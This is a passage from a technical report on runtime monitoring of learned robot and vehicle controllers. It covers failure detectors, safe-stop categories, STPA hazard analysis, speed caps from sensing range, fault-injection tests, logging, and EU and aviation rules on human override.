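A monitor can also cancel the remaining commands as soon as something goes wrong. *ChunkAct* (2026) describes a simulated robot that dropped a can while carrying it. The chunk of commands ended at once with an error report, and a language model made a new plan from the can's actual position. Recovery added delay, since four of the planner's eight calls in the 22-second run were used to locate the can again. This was a single successful run, so it does not establish how reliable the mechanism is.

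The monitor needs evidence of what has physically happened. *Physical AI* points out that a closed gripper does not prove that the robot is holding anything. The monitor must also respond in time. *ForkCast* (2026) decides whether to continue or make a repair, such as moving the camera, only at the boundary between chunks. That may be soon enough if an object has moved, but with a one-second chunk it could be too late to avoid a person's hand.

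The model's uncertainty was a poor signal for when to end a chunk of actions early. Li and colleagues tested a method that generates several candidate chunks and ends the current chunk if the candidates differ widely. The method never did better than the best fixed chunk length, and it failed on the stationary and fast belts. Generating the candidates delayed the next chunk. Uncertainty was also high when several actions would have worked equally well, and it could be low even when an object was about to move away.

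*VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each part of its input, to set how long the robot follows each chunk of predicted actions before the model predicts a new one. The robot follows chunks for longer in free motion than during grasping and placing. This suits the task, but a person can reach into the robot's path just as easily during free motion.

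### Three failure detectors

Researchers have built detectors that try to recognise when a policy is failing at its task. Three of them show the main approaches:

| Detector | Signal | Main test on real robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (2024) | Disagreement between successive chunks, plus a check of the video | Pushing a chair, 20 runs | Caught 10 of 10 failures, with 1 false alarm in 10 successes |
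| FAIL-Detect (2025) | How unusual the images and joint positions are | Folding a towel and wiping up a spill with two arms | Balanced accuracy of about 74% |
| SAFE (2025) | The model's internal signals | 13 tasks with one arm, 780 runs | Ranked a failed run above a successful one 87% of the time on familiar tasks and 64% on new ones |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed. Guessing would score 50 per cent on both this measure and the one SAFE uses.

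Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) describe Sentinel in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. It monitors policies that plan a robot's motion in chunks. Successive chunks overlap in time, and a policy that is working well should plan much the same motion for the overlap. Sentinel adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that 95 per cent of successful runs stayed below. This catches erratic movement but misses failures in which the robot moves smoothly, such as when it puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. In simulations where most failures were of this second kind, comparing chunks caught 44 per cent of them. Adding the video check raised this to 93 per cent, but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points.

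The chair result is based on little data. Agia and colleagues set the detector's threshold from ten successful runs, and the lowest false-alarm rate that ten runs can guarantee is about 9 per cent, not 5. The detector caught all ten failures, but this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 26 per cent of failures.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) designed FAIL-Detect to learn from successful runs alone, because nobody can collect an example of every way to fail (*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*). Its threshold varies through the task, because a reading that is normal while the robot folds a towel may be abnormal while it reaches for one. The 74 per cent figure averages the results of the best of several scoring methods in each test, so an engineer who must choose one method in advance should expect a somewhat lower figure.

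SAFE trains a small network on successful and failed runs and sets its threshold from the successful ones. The network adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

### How much warning they give

Sentinel raised its alarm an average of 9.6 seconds into the failed chair runs. Agia and colleagues say it detects failures as they happen and does not aim to predict them. They describe the overhead of comparing chunks as negligible, but Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step when they ran the comparison with 256 sampled chunks, against about 0.04 seconds for their own method. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the comparison usually raised the alarm after a successful run would have finished. The video check is slower, taking an average of 14 seconds to respond.

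SAFE sometimes gave much earlier warnings. With one model in simulation, it had already flagged 40 per cent of failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to a scene that the model handles badly, which would be a good reason not to start the task.

None of these detectors measures danger to people. One of SAFE's test tasks was to put a knife on a plate. A run counted as a success if the knife ended up there, and it would have counted even if the blade had passed close to someone's hand. A robot near people still needs separate limits on distance, speed and force.

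### New tasks and changed scenes

On the real robot, SAFE dropped from 87 per cent on familiar tasks to 64 per cent on new ones, which matters most for robots meant to attempt any task. In simulation, it dropped from 81 to 78 per cent. *SAFE* suggests that failures on the real robot were more varied. Scores based on the model's own confidence in its output did no better than guessing on the new real-robot tasks, at 46 to 54 per cent. The false-alarm rate also exceeded the chosen limit in three of five sets of tests, because a threshold set on familiar tasks did not carry over to new ones.

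FAIL-Detect had similar trouble when Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With a threshold calibrated under ordinary conditions, it sometimes flagged nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones. Recalibrating the threshold for each new condition helped, but this requires successful runs under that condition. Xu and colleagues add that many of the successes were slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified.

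In a simulated test with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, Sentinel's comparison of chunks correctly passed 93 per cent of successful runs, while three detectors that looked for unfamiliar images wrongly flagged all of them. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that an unusual input is weak evidence of an error.

*ReAP* (2026) predicts risk from the robot's planned actions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) looks for signs of failure during a run, and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) aims to detect failures efficiently in models adapted to particular tasks. *FailBench* (2026) tests how reliably vision-language models judge whether a robot has succeeded, a judgement that Sentinel's video check relies on.

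### What the robot does after an alarm

The right response depends on what the robot is touching and carrying:

| Response | When it suits | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The arm is clear of people and can support its load | It keeps pressing on a trapped hand |
| Retreat | The path just travelled is still clear | Someone may have stepped into that path, or the load may catch on something |
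| Ask for help | The robot can wait safely | The answer may come too late |
| Protective stop | A person is too close, or a limit has failed | The robot may fall or drop its load if the stop cuts the power |

Failure detectors raise false alarms too often to justify a hard stop each time, so an alarm usually justifies one of the first three responses. A simpler device, such as a light curtain or a force limit, should trigger a protective stop.

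Cutting the power is a good last resort for a fixed arm. Many industrial arms have spring-applied brakes that hold the joints in place when the power fails. The gripper needs separate attention because not every type keeps its load without power. A spring-closed gripper does, but a suction gripper eventually lets go after its pump stops, and a box that falls one metre lands at 4.4 metres per second.

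Locking the joints isn't enough to stop a walking robot safely. In mid-step, its centre of mass is often not above the foot on the ground, so it topples. If a robot 1.7 metres tall fell rigidly from upright, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour).

Safety standards allow a machine to stop without losing power immediately. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. An emergency stop, which a person triggers, must be category 0 or 1. ISO 10218-1, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, also permits category 2 for a protective stop if a monitor checks that the robot stays still.

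A walking robot's emergency stop therefore has to be a category 1 stop in practice, which gives it time to kneel or sit before the power goes off. The stop signal should go directly to the balance controller, which must keep its power until the robot is down. This makes the balance controller, whose failure rate is still unknown, part of the safety system. ISO's standard for such robots is still a draft. For now, people should stay farther away than the robot, or anything it is carrying, could reach in a fall.

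## Turning warning signs into rules: practice and law in 2026

To build a monitor for any of the three warning signs, an engineer has to translate a harm, such as an injured pedestrian, into a number in the software. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It examines the commands and feedback in a control loop, which is also where runtime monitors operate.

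### From a harm to a missing check

Older methods, such as fault trees, focus on parts that may fail. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its legs, the touchdown sensors produced false signals. This was normal for the sensors, but the software requirements did not include it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

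The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that can lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole machine, so "the van is too close to a person to stop" qualifies and "the brakes fail" does not.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what issues each command and what feedback they receive.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands (or missing commands) that create a hazard in a particular situation.
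4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a safe one might have no effect.

Suppose a company runs driverless delivery vans on city streets at up to 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second). Each van has cameras, a laser scanner and radar. A learned planner chooses its path and speed, and a separate brake controller can stop it. There is a stop button on the outside, and a remote worker can also send a stop signal. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and they describe the list as provably complete. Each one points to a check that the van needs:

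| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the van | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Absent when needed | The planner does not brake for a person whom the dazzled cameras miss | A second, independent type of sensor |
| Present when harmful | The planner commands 13.9 m/s with only 15 metres of clear road in view | A speed cap based on sensing range |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The stop signal reaches the brakes too late | A regular test of the override path |
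| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The van keeps its speed for passing a cyclist after glare has hidden the cyclist | A command lifetime |

The same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. For larger systems, *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) uses a separate table for each command, listing the situations in which the command causes a hazard. Reversing an entry gives a constraint. For example, "the van keeps its speed after glare has hidden the cyclist" becomes "the van must not keep its speed after glare has hidden a cyclist".

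A constraint still needs a place in the machine where a monitor can check it. Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, worked through this for a simulated emergency braking system. When its brake controller starts to brake, it sends a status message telling the speed controller to release the throttle. The hazard arises if the throttle stays on. They identified three possible causes, each of which led to a different rule:

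- The speed controller may ignore the message, so a monitor there checks that it releases the throttle whenever the status shows braking.
- The network may delay the message, so a network monitor checks that the gap between successive data packets stays below a limit, T_safe.
- The brake controller may not update the status, so a monitor there checks that the status shows braking whenever the car slows faster than a set rate.

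Leveson and Thomas, who have a stake in STPA, report that in comparisons it found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Newcomers can get stuck when building scenarios, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure that also makes gaps easier to find.

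According to *RL-STPA* (2026), analysts have to reinterpret STPA's steps for trained neural controllers, because the steps map most clearly onto engineered components. For a runtime monitor, analysts can assume, as in Simplex, that the learned controller may issue any command at any time. STPA considers the worst case and gives no probabilities, so engineers have to get their thresholds from calculations and tests.

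### A speed cap from sensing range

The van should always be able to stop within the road that its sensors have confirmed as clear. If D is the length of that road, t the total delay and a the braking, the stopping-distance formula gives the condition

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ D

Multiplying by 2a and rearranging gives v² + 2atv − 2aD ≤ 0. The highest speed that satisfies this is

v_max = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

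With 30 metres of visibility, braking of 6 metres per second squared and a total delay of 0.4 seconds, the speed cap is 19.1 − 2.4 = 16.7 metres per second (60 kilometres per hour). If the fallback is a person who needs 2.7 seconds, the average takeover time in driver studies, the cap drops to 8.7 metres per second (31 kilometres per hour). Adding the 0.4 seconds that the monitor and the brakes need lowers it to 8.0 metres per second.

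The table gives the cap in metres per second for a delay of 0.4 seconds (automatic) or 2.7 seconds (person), on a dry road and on a wet road that halves the braking:

| Clear road confirmed | Automatic, dry | Automatic, wet | Person, dry | Person, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8.8 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 20 m | 13.3 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 30 m | 16.7 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| 60 m | 24.5 | 17.8 | 15.1 | 12.5 |

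With 30 metres of clear road, a wet surface lowers the speed cap by 27 per cent under automatic braking but by only 13 per cent when a person is the fallback, because the van covers most of its stopping distance while the person is reacting. Better brakes therefore help little when a machine relies on a person to stop it. To drive at its top speed on a dry road, the van needs 22 metres of clear road with automatic braking and 54 metres with a person as the fallback.

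D must be the sensors' actual range in the present conditions, which may be far below the advertised range. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. A designer needs the same figures to set the speed cap. If the sensor data can be 0.2 seconds old when the monitor checks them, that time adds to the delay and lowers the speed cap for a 30-metre range from 16.7 to 15.7 metres per second.

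The formula assumes that anything at the edge of the clear road is stationary. If it could be a cyclist riding towards the van at 5 metres per second, the speed cap for 30 metres of clear road falls to 12.4 metres per second. People who step out from behind parked vehicles are harder to allow for. If the van treated every hidden space as occupied, it would have to drive very slowly on most streets, so designers have to assume how often and how fast people step out.

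### Three rules for the delivery van

A usable rule has five parts: a signal, a threshold, a persistence time, a response and a condition for resuming. The persistence time is how long the signal must stay past the threshold before the rule acts. These are example values for the van, which its engineers would have to confirm or replace through testing:

| | Loss of independent sensing | Failed override self-test | Command outliving confidence |
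|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | N, the number of independent sensor types working | A test pulse on each stop line every 0.1 s, and a brake test before each trip | A, the age of the data behind the current command, and c, the confidence in the scene |
| Threshold | N below 2 | No pulse, or a failed brake test | A above 0.3 s, or c below 0.6 |
| Persistence time | 0.3 s, or none if N is 0 | 1 s for the pulse, none for the brake test | None for A, 0.2 s for c |
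| Response | Crawl, or stop at once if N is 0 | Leave traffic and stop, or stay parked | Stop at once for A, slow down for c |
| Resume when | N is at least 2 for 10 s | Both tests pass and a person confirms | A is below 0.3 s and c above 0.8 for 2 s |

In formal notation, with the responses numbered from 1 (slow down) to 4 (stop at once), the rules are:

- always (N < 2 for 0.3 s → step ≥ 2 until N ≥ 2 for 10 s)
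- always (N = 0 → step = 4 until N ≥ 2 for 10 s)
- always (no pulse for 1 s or brake test failed → step ≥ 3 until both tests pass and a person confirms)
- always (A > 0.3 s → step = 4 until A < 0.3 s and c > 0.8 for 2 s)
- always (c < 0.6 for 0.2 s → step ≥ 1 until A < 0.3 s and c > 0.8 for 2 s)

Writing the rules this way exposes gaps that can be hard to see in ordinary language, such as a response with no rule for returning to normal operation. Software can also turn temporal-logic rules into monitors automatically. Abate and colleagues built their monitor as a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them when events occur.

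Under the sensing rule, a sensor type counts towards N only if its latest data are less than 0.2 seconds old, it passes its self-check, and it has its own power supply and clock. A camera and a scanner on the same power supply count as one. If two types disagree about how much road is clear, the van uses the shorter distance to calculate its speed cap.

The override rule needs two tests because a pulse shows only that the line is intact. In the brake test, a stop signal must produce measurable braking before the van leaves the depot. Both stop lines go to the brake controller without passing through the planner's computer. The remote worker's line also needs the phone network, so an outage would affect the whole fleet at once. For that reason, a van that loses the pulse pulls over instead of stopping in its lane.

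The network's own score is a poor choice for c because such scores only weakly predicted missed objects in tests. Better evidence would include an object that keeps changing class, as happened in Tempe, or one that appears and vanishes. As in many Simplex designs, the condition for resuming (0.8) is stricter than the one for slowing down (0.6).

Persistence times use up part of the time budget. The van travels 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds at top speed. That delay is acceptable while one sensor type is still working, but not when none are.

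### A ladder of responses

| Step | What the van does | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow down | Brakes gently to half its speed cap and does not overtake | Low confidence |
| 2. Crawl | Slows to 3 m/s, from which it can stop within 2 metres, and moves to step 3 after 30 seconds | One sensor type left |
| 3. Leave traffic and stop | Drives to the nearest safe place outside the lane | Failed override test, or 30 seconds at a crawl |
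| 4. Stop at once | Brakes along the last path that passed its checks, at up to 6 m/s² | No working sensors, an expired command or a collision |

When several rules apply, the van takes the highest step that any of them requires. Suppose it is driving at 12 metres per second with 30 metres of clear road when low sun dazzles the cameras. Confidence falls, and 0.2 seconds later the van begins to slow to 8.4 metres per second, half its cap. The scanner and radar still work, so it takes no higher step. Three seconds later, spray from a lorry covers the scanner, which leaves only the radar, and the van slows to a crawl. By then, the first step has reduced its stopping distance from 17 metres to 9.

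Steps 2 and 3 require the van to keep moving, so they suit a sensor or communication fault but not the moments after a collision. The Cruise crash is why every collision goes straight to step 4. The van then stays where it is until a person has checked around and beneath it.

On a route with faster traffic, a crawling van would itself be a hazard, so the designers would have to replace step 2 with an earlier exit.

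### Testing the rules by fault injection

In fault injection, engineers deliberately create faults to test whether the right monitor responds in time. Gautham and colleagues made their simulated brake controller send the wrong status, so the throttle stayed on during braking. The gap to the obstacle shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The monitor at the brake controller caught the fault well before that. The monitors at the speed controller and on the network never detected it, because everything they could check was normal.

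In a second test, unwanted messages on the car's network delayed the sensor data. The network monitor raised the alarm much earlier than the monitor that checked whether the car was slowing. These two simulated scenarios show the value of monitoring at several points, but not how reliable the monitors are.

For the van, the tests might include:

| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Cover the cameras and scanner together | The van starts to crawl after 0.3 seconds |
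| Repeat an old camera image with new timestamps | The age check detects nothing, so a comparison with the scanner must catch it |
| Cut the stop button's line while the van is moving | The van leaves traffic and stops |
| Freeze the planner's computer for half a second | The brake controller acts when the command's data are 0.3 seconds old |
| Remove a sensor fault for one second, then restore it | The van does not speed up in between |

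The timing of a fault affects how much a test reveals. Tsai and Hariri activated faults near checkpoints, restricted areas and points where fuel margins were small, to see whether the monitor would respond before recovery became impossible. The equivalent test for the van is to freeze its cameras while it is travelling at its speed cap.

Some faults appear only on the real computer. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, used hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the driving software runs on the type of small computer a vehicle would carry, connected to a simulator. With camera images missing, the share of successful runs was:

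| Images missing | Following a vehicle | Sharp bend | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

This result shows a weakness in the van's third rule. The cameras in the test supplied ten images a second, so one missing image leaves a gap of only 0.2 seconds. If the missing images are scattered, a limit of 0.3 seconds will rarely trigger, even at a loss rate that makes nearly half of the overtaking attempts fail. The van needs another rule that counts missing images over a longer period. For example, the rule could forbid overtaking when more than one of the last hundred images is missing.

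Yuan and Kurdahi also flipped bits in the computer's memory registers. Faults in the control software did the most damage and faults in perception did the least, because control errors go straight to the steering and brakes. This supports placing the last check next to the actuators.

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that writing the scenarios for such tests by hand takes 12 hours per type of fault, and that their language model reduces this to 10 minutes. For 20 types and 1,000 runs, the total falls from 440 hours to about 203, nearly all of which is spent on the runs. The generated tests were somewhat too mild in the hardest case, overtaking with 10 per cent image loss, where 62 per cent of runs succeeded, compared with 55 per cent in the handmade tests. The model also does not yet use timing measurements when it generates a test, and timing is central to the problem of commands that stay in force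 after confidence in them has lapsed.

A thousand runs provide only 50 for each type of fault. If the monitor caught all 50, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 6 per cent of faults of that type. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a miss for each type, or about 60 hours at 12 minutes a run.

### Which figures to log

Each time a rule acts, the van should record:

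- the rule, its threshold and the software version
- the times at which the fault began (if known), the monitor detected it, the speed changed and the van stopped
- the speed and the confirmed clear distance at each of those times
- whether the danger was real
- how long the van took to resume, and whether the same rule acted again within a minute

The operator also needs the hours and distance driven, since a count of alarms means little without them. NHTSA's letter to Tesla is a useful model. In it, the agency requests the number of misses, false alarms, correct alarms and correct silences, and the date and reason for any change to the camera monitor's settings. It also asks Tesla to define "regressions", a term the company uses in its internal performance reports, and to state whether the definition has changed. Without fixed definitions, an operator cannot tell whether a new version is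 better than the last.

The number of missed dangers is the hardest figure to collect, because a miss leaves no alarm in the log. One way to find misses is to run a random sample of uneventful driving through a slower, more accurate detector and have people check where it disagrees with the monitor. Operators should also log every failed override test, including those in the depot, because a stop line that fails once a month needs repair even if nobody has yet had to use it.

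### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many that serve as safety components of products. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". They should also be aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

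The van's override rule fits Article 14 well, and its ladder fits Article 15. But the articles don't specify a response time, an interval for testing a stop button, a minimum number of sensors, or whether a stop signal may pass through the AI system's own computer. The meaning of "safe state" is also unsettled for a walking robot.

Technical standards are meant to fill in such details, and a company that follows the official ones is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

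The delay is one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The dates now depend on the type of system:

| System | High-risk requirements |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
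| AI built into products under EU safety law, such as machinery | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Reach manufacturers through the laws for each sector |

National Law Review lists critical infrastructure under the first date and machinery under the second. A pavement delivery robot would probably count as machinery, and its maker should also check the machinery regulation, which the Omnibus amended. The delivery van is a road vehicle and falls in the last row. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. For now, the van's maker mainly has to follow vehicle approval rules, including those of the United Nations.

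Systems already on the market may have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the new law clarifies their grace period. Under the Act, the high-risk rules apply to most of these systems only after a significant change in design. Companies often retrain learned controllers, so it will matter a great deal whether retraining a network counts as such a change.

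A company can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Surve and colleagues point out that certification does not show that a machine is safe. In their invented example of an autonomous fleet, about 90 per cent of the audit items conformed to the standard, but only 34 per cent of those fell into their high-assurance category. The figures depend on how they built the example, but the distinction is sound, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its stop buttons without finding out whether the buttons work.

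### Aviation guidance on machine learning

Aviation authorities have published more specific ideas about machine learning, but most are not yet binding. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a concept paper on AI that assists people or works alongside them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. The FAA's roadmap from the same year distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that continues to learn in service. A fixed network is much easier to approve, because the version in the aircraft is the one the manufacturer tested.

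Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, find a common pattern in this guidance, in a process standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are developing, and in research on spacecraft. A learned component works behind an independently designed monitor and within hard limits, while a person supervises. Across aviation, space and nuclear power, they identify five requirements:

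- a validated reference, such as a physics model, that makes the final decision
- an independent check on every important action
- explicit handling of unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty
- a person who can override the system
- documentation throughout the system's life

The researchers work for MSBAI, which built its product around this pattern, and they write in their summary that guidance "now requires" it. That is too strong for aviation. They acknowledge later that their sources include concept papers, roadmaps and an unfinished standard, and do not form a single certification regime. But guidance is clearly moving toward the pattern, in line with F3269, a runtime assurance standard that manufacturers can already use.

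The van's rules would meet the second and fourth requirements. They would only partly meet the third, because they respond to low confidence but don't test for unfamiliar scenes. Aviation guidance also leaves the designer to decide how independent a monitor has to be. Reviewers might disagree about whether a monitor with different software but the same training data is independent enough.

### Government guidance on industrial control

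In December 2025, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Australia and several partner countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs industrial plants. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and not to let large language models make them. They also advise building in fail-safes so that an AI failure does not disrupt critical processes. The guidance is not legally binding.

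Nuclear regulators go further in some respects. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, as set out in a 2024 assessment, and a rule proposed in 2026 for very small reactors anticipates autonomous operation. They also cite operating experience with digital control systems, where the main concern about common-cause failure was a software fault present in every identical copy.

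None of these documents gives a threshold or a deadline, so a plant operator has to base both on the physical process. If a tank takes 20 minutes to overflow, an operator has time to question an AI system's valve command and reverse it. A turbine that loses its load can reach a dangerous speed within seconds, so it needs an automatic trip that the AI system cannot change or delay.
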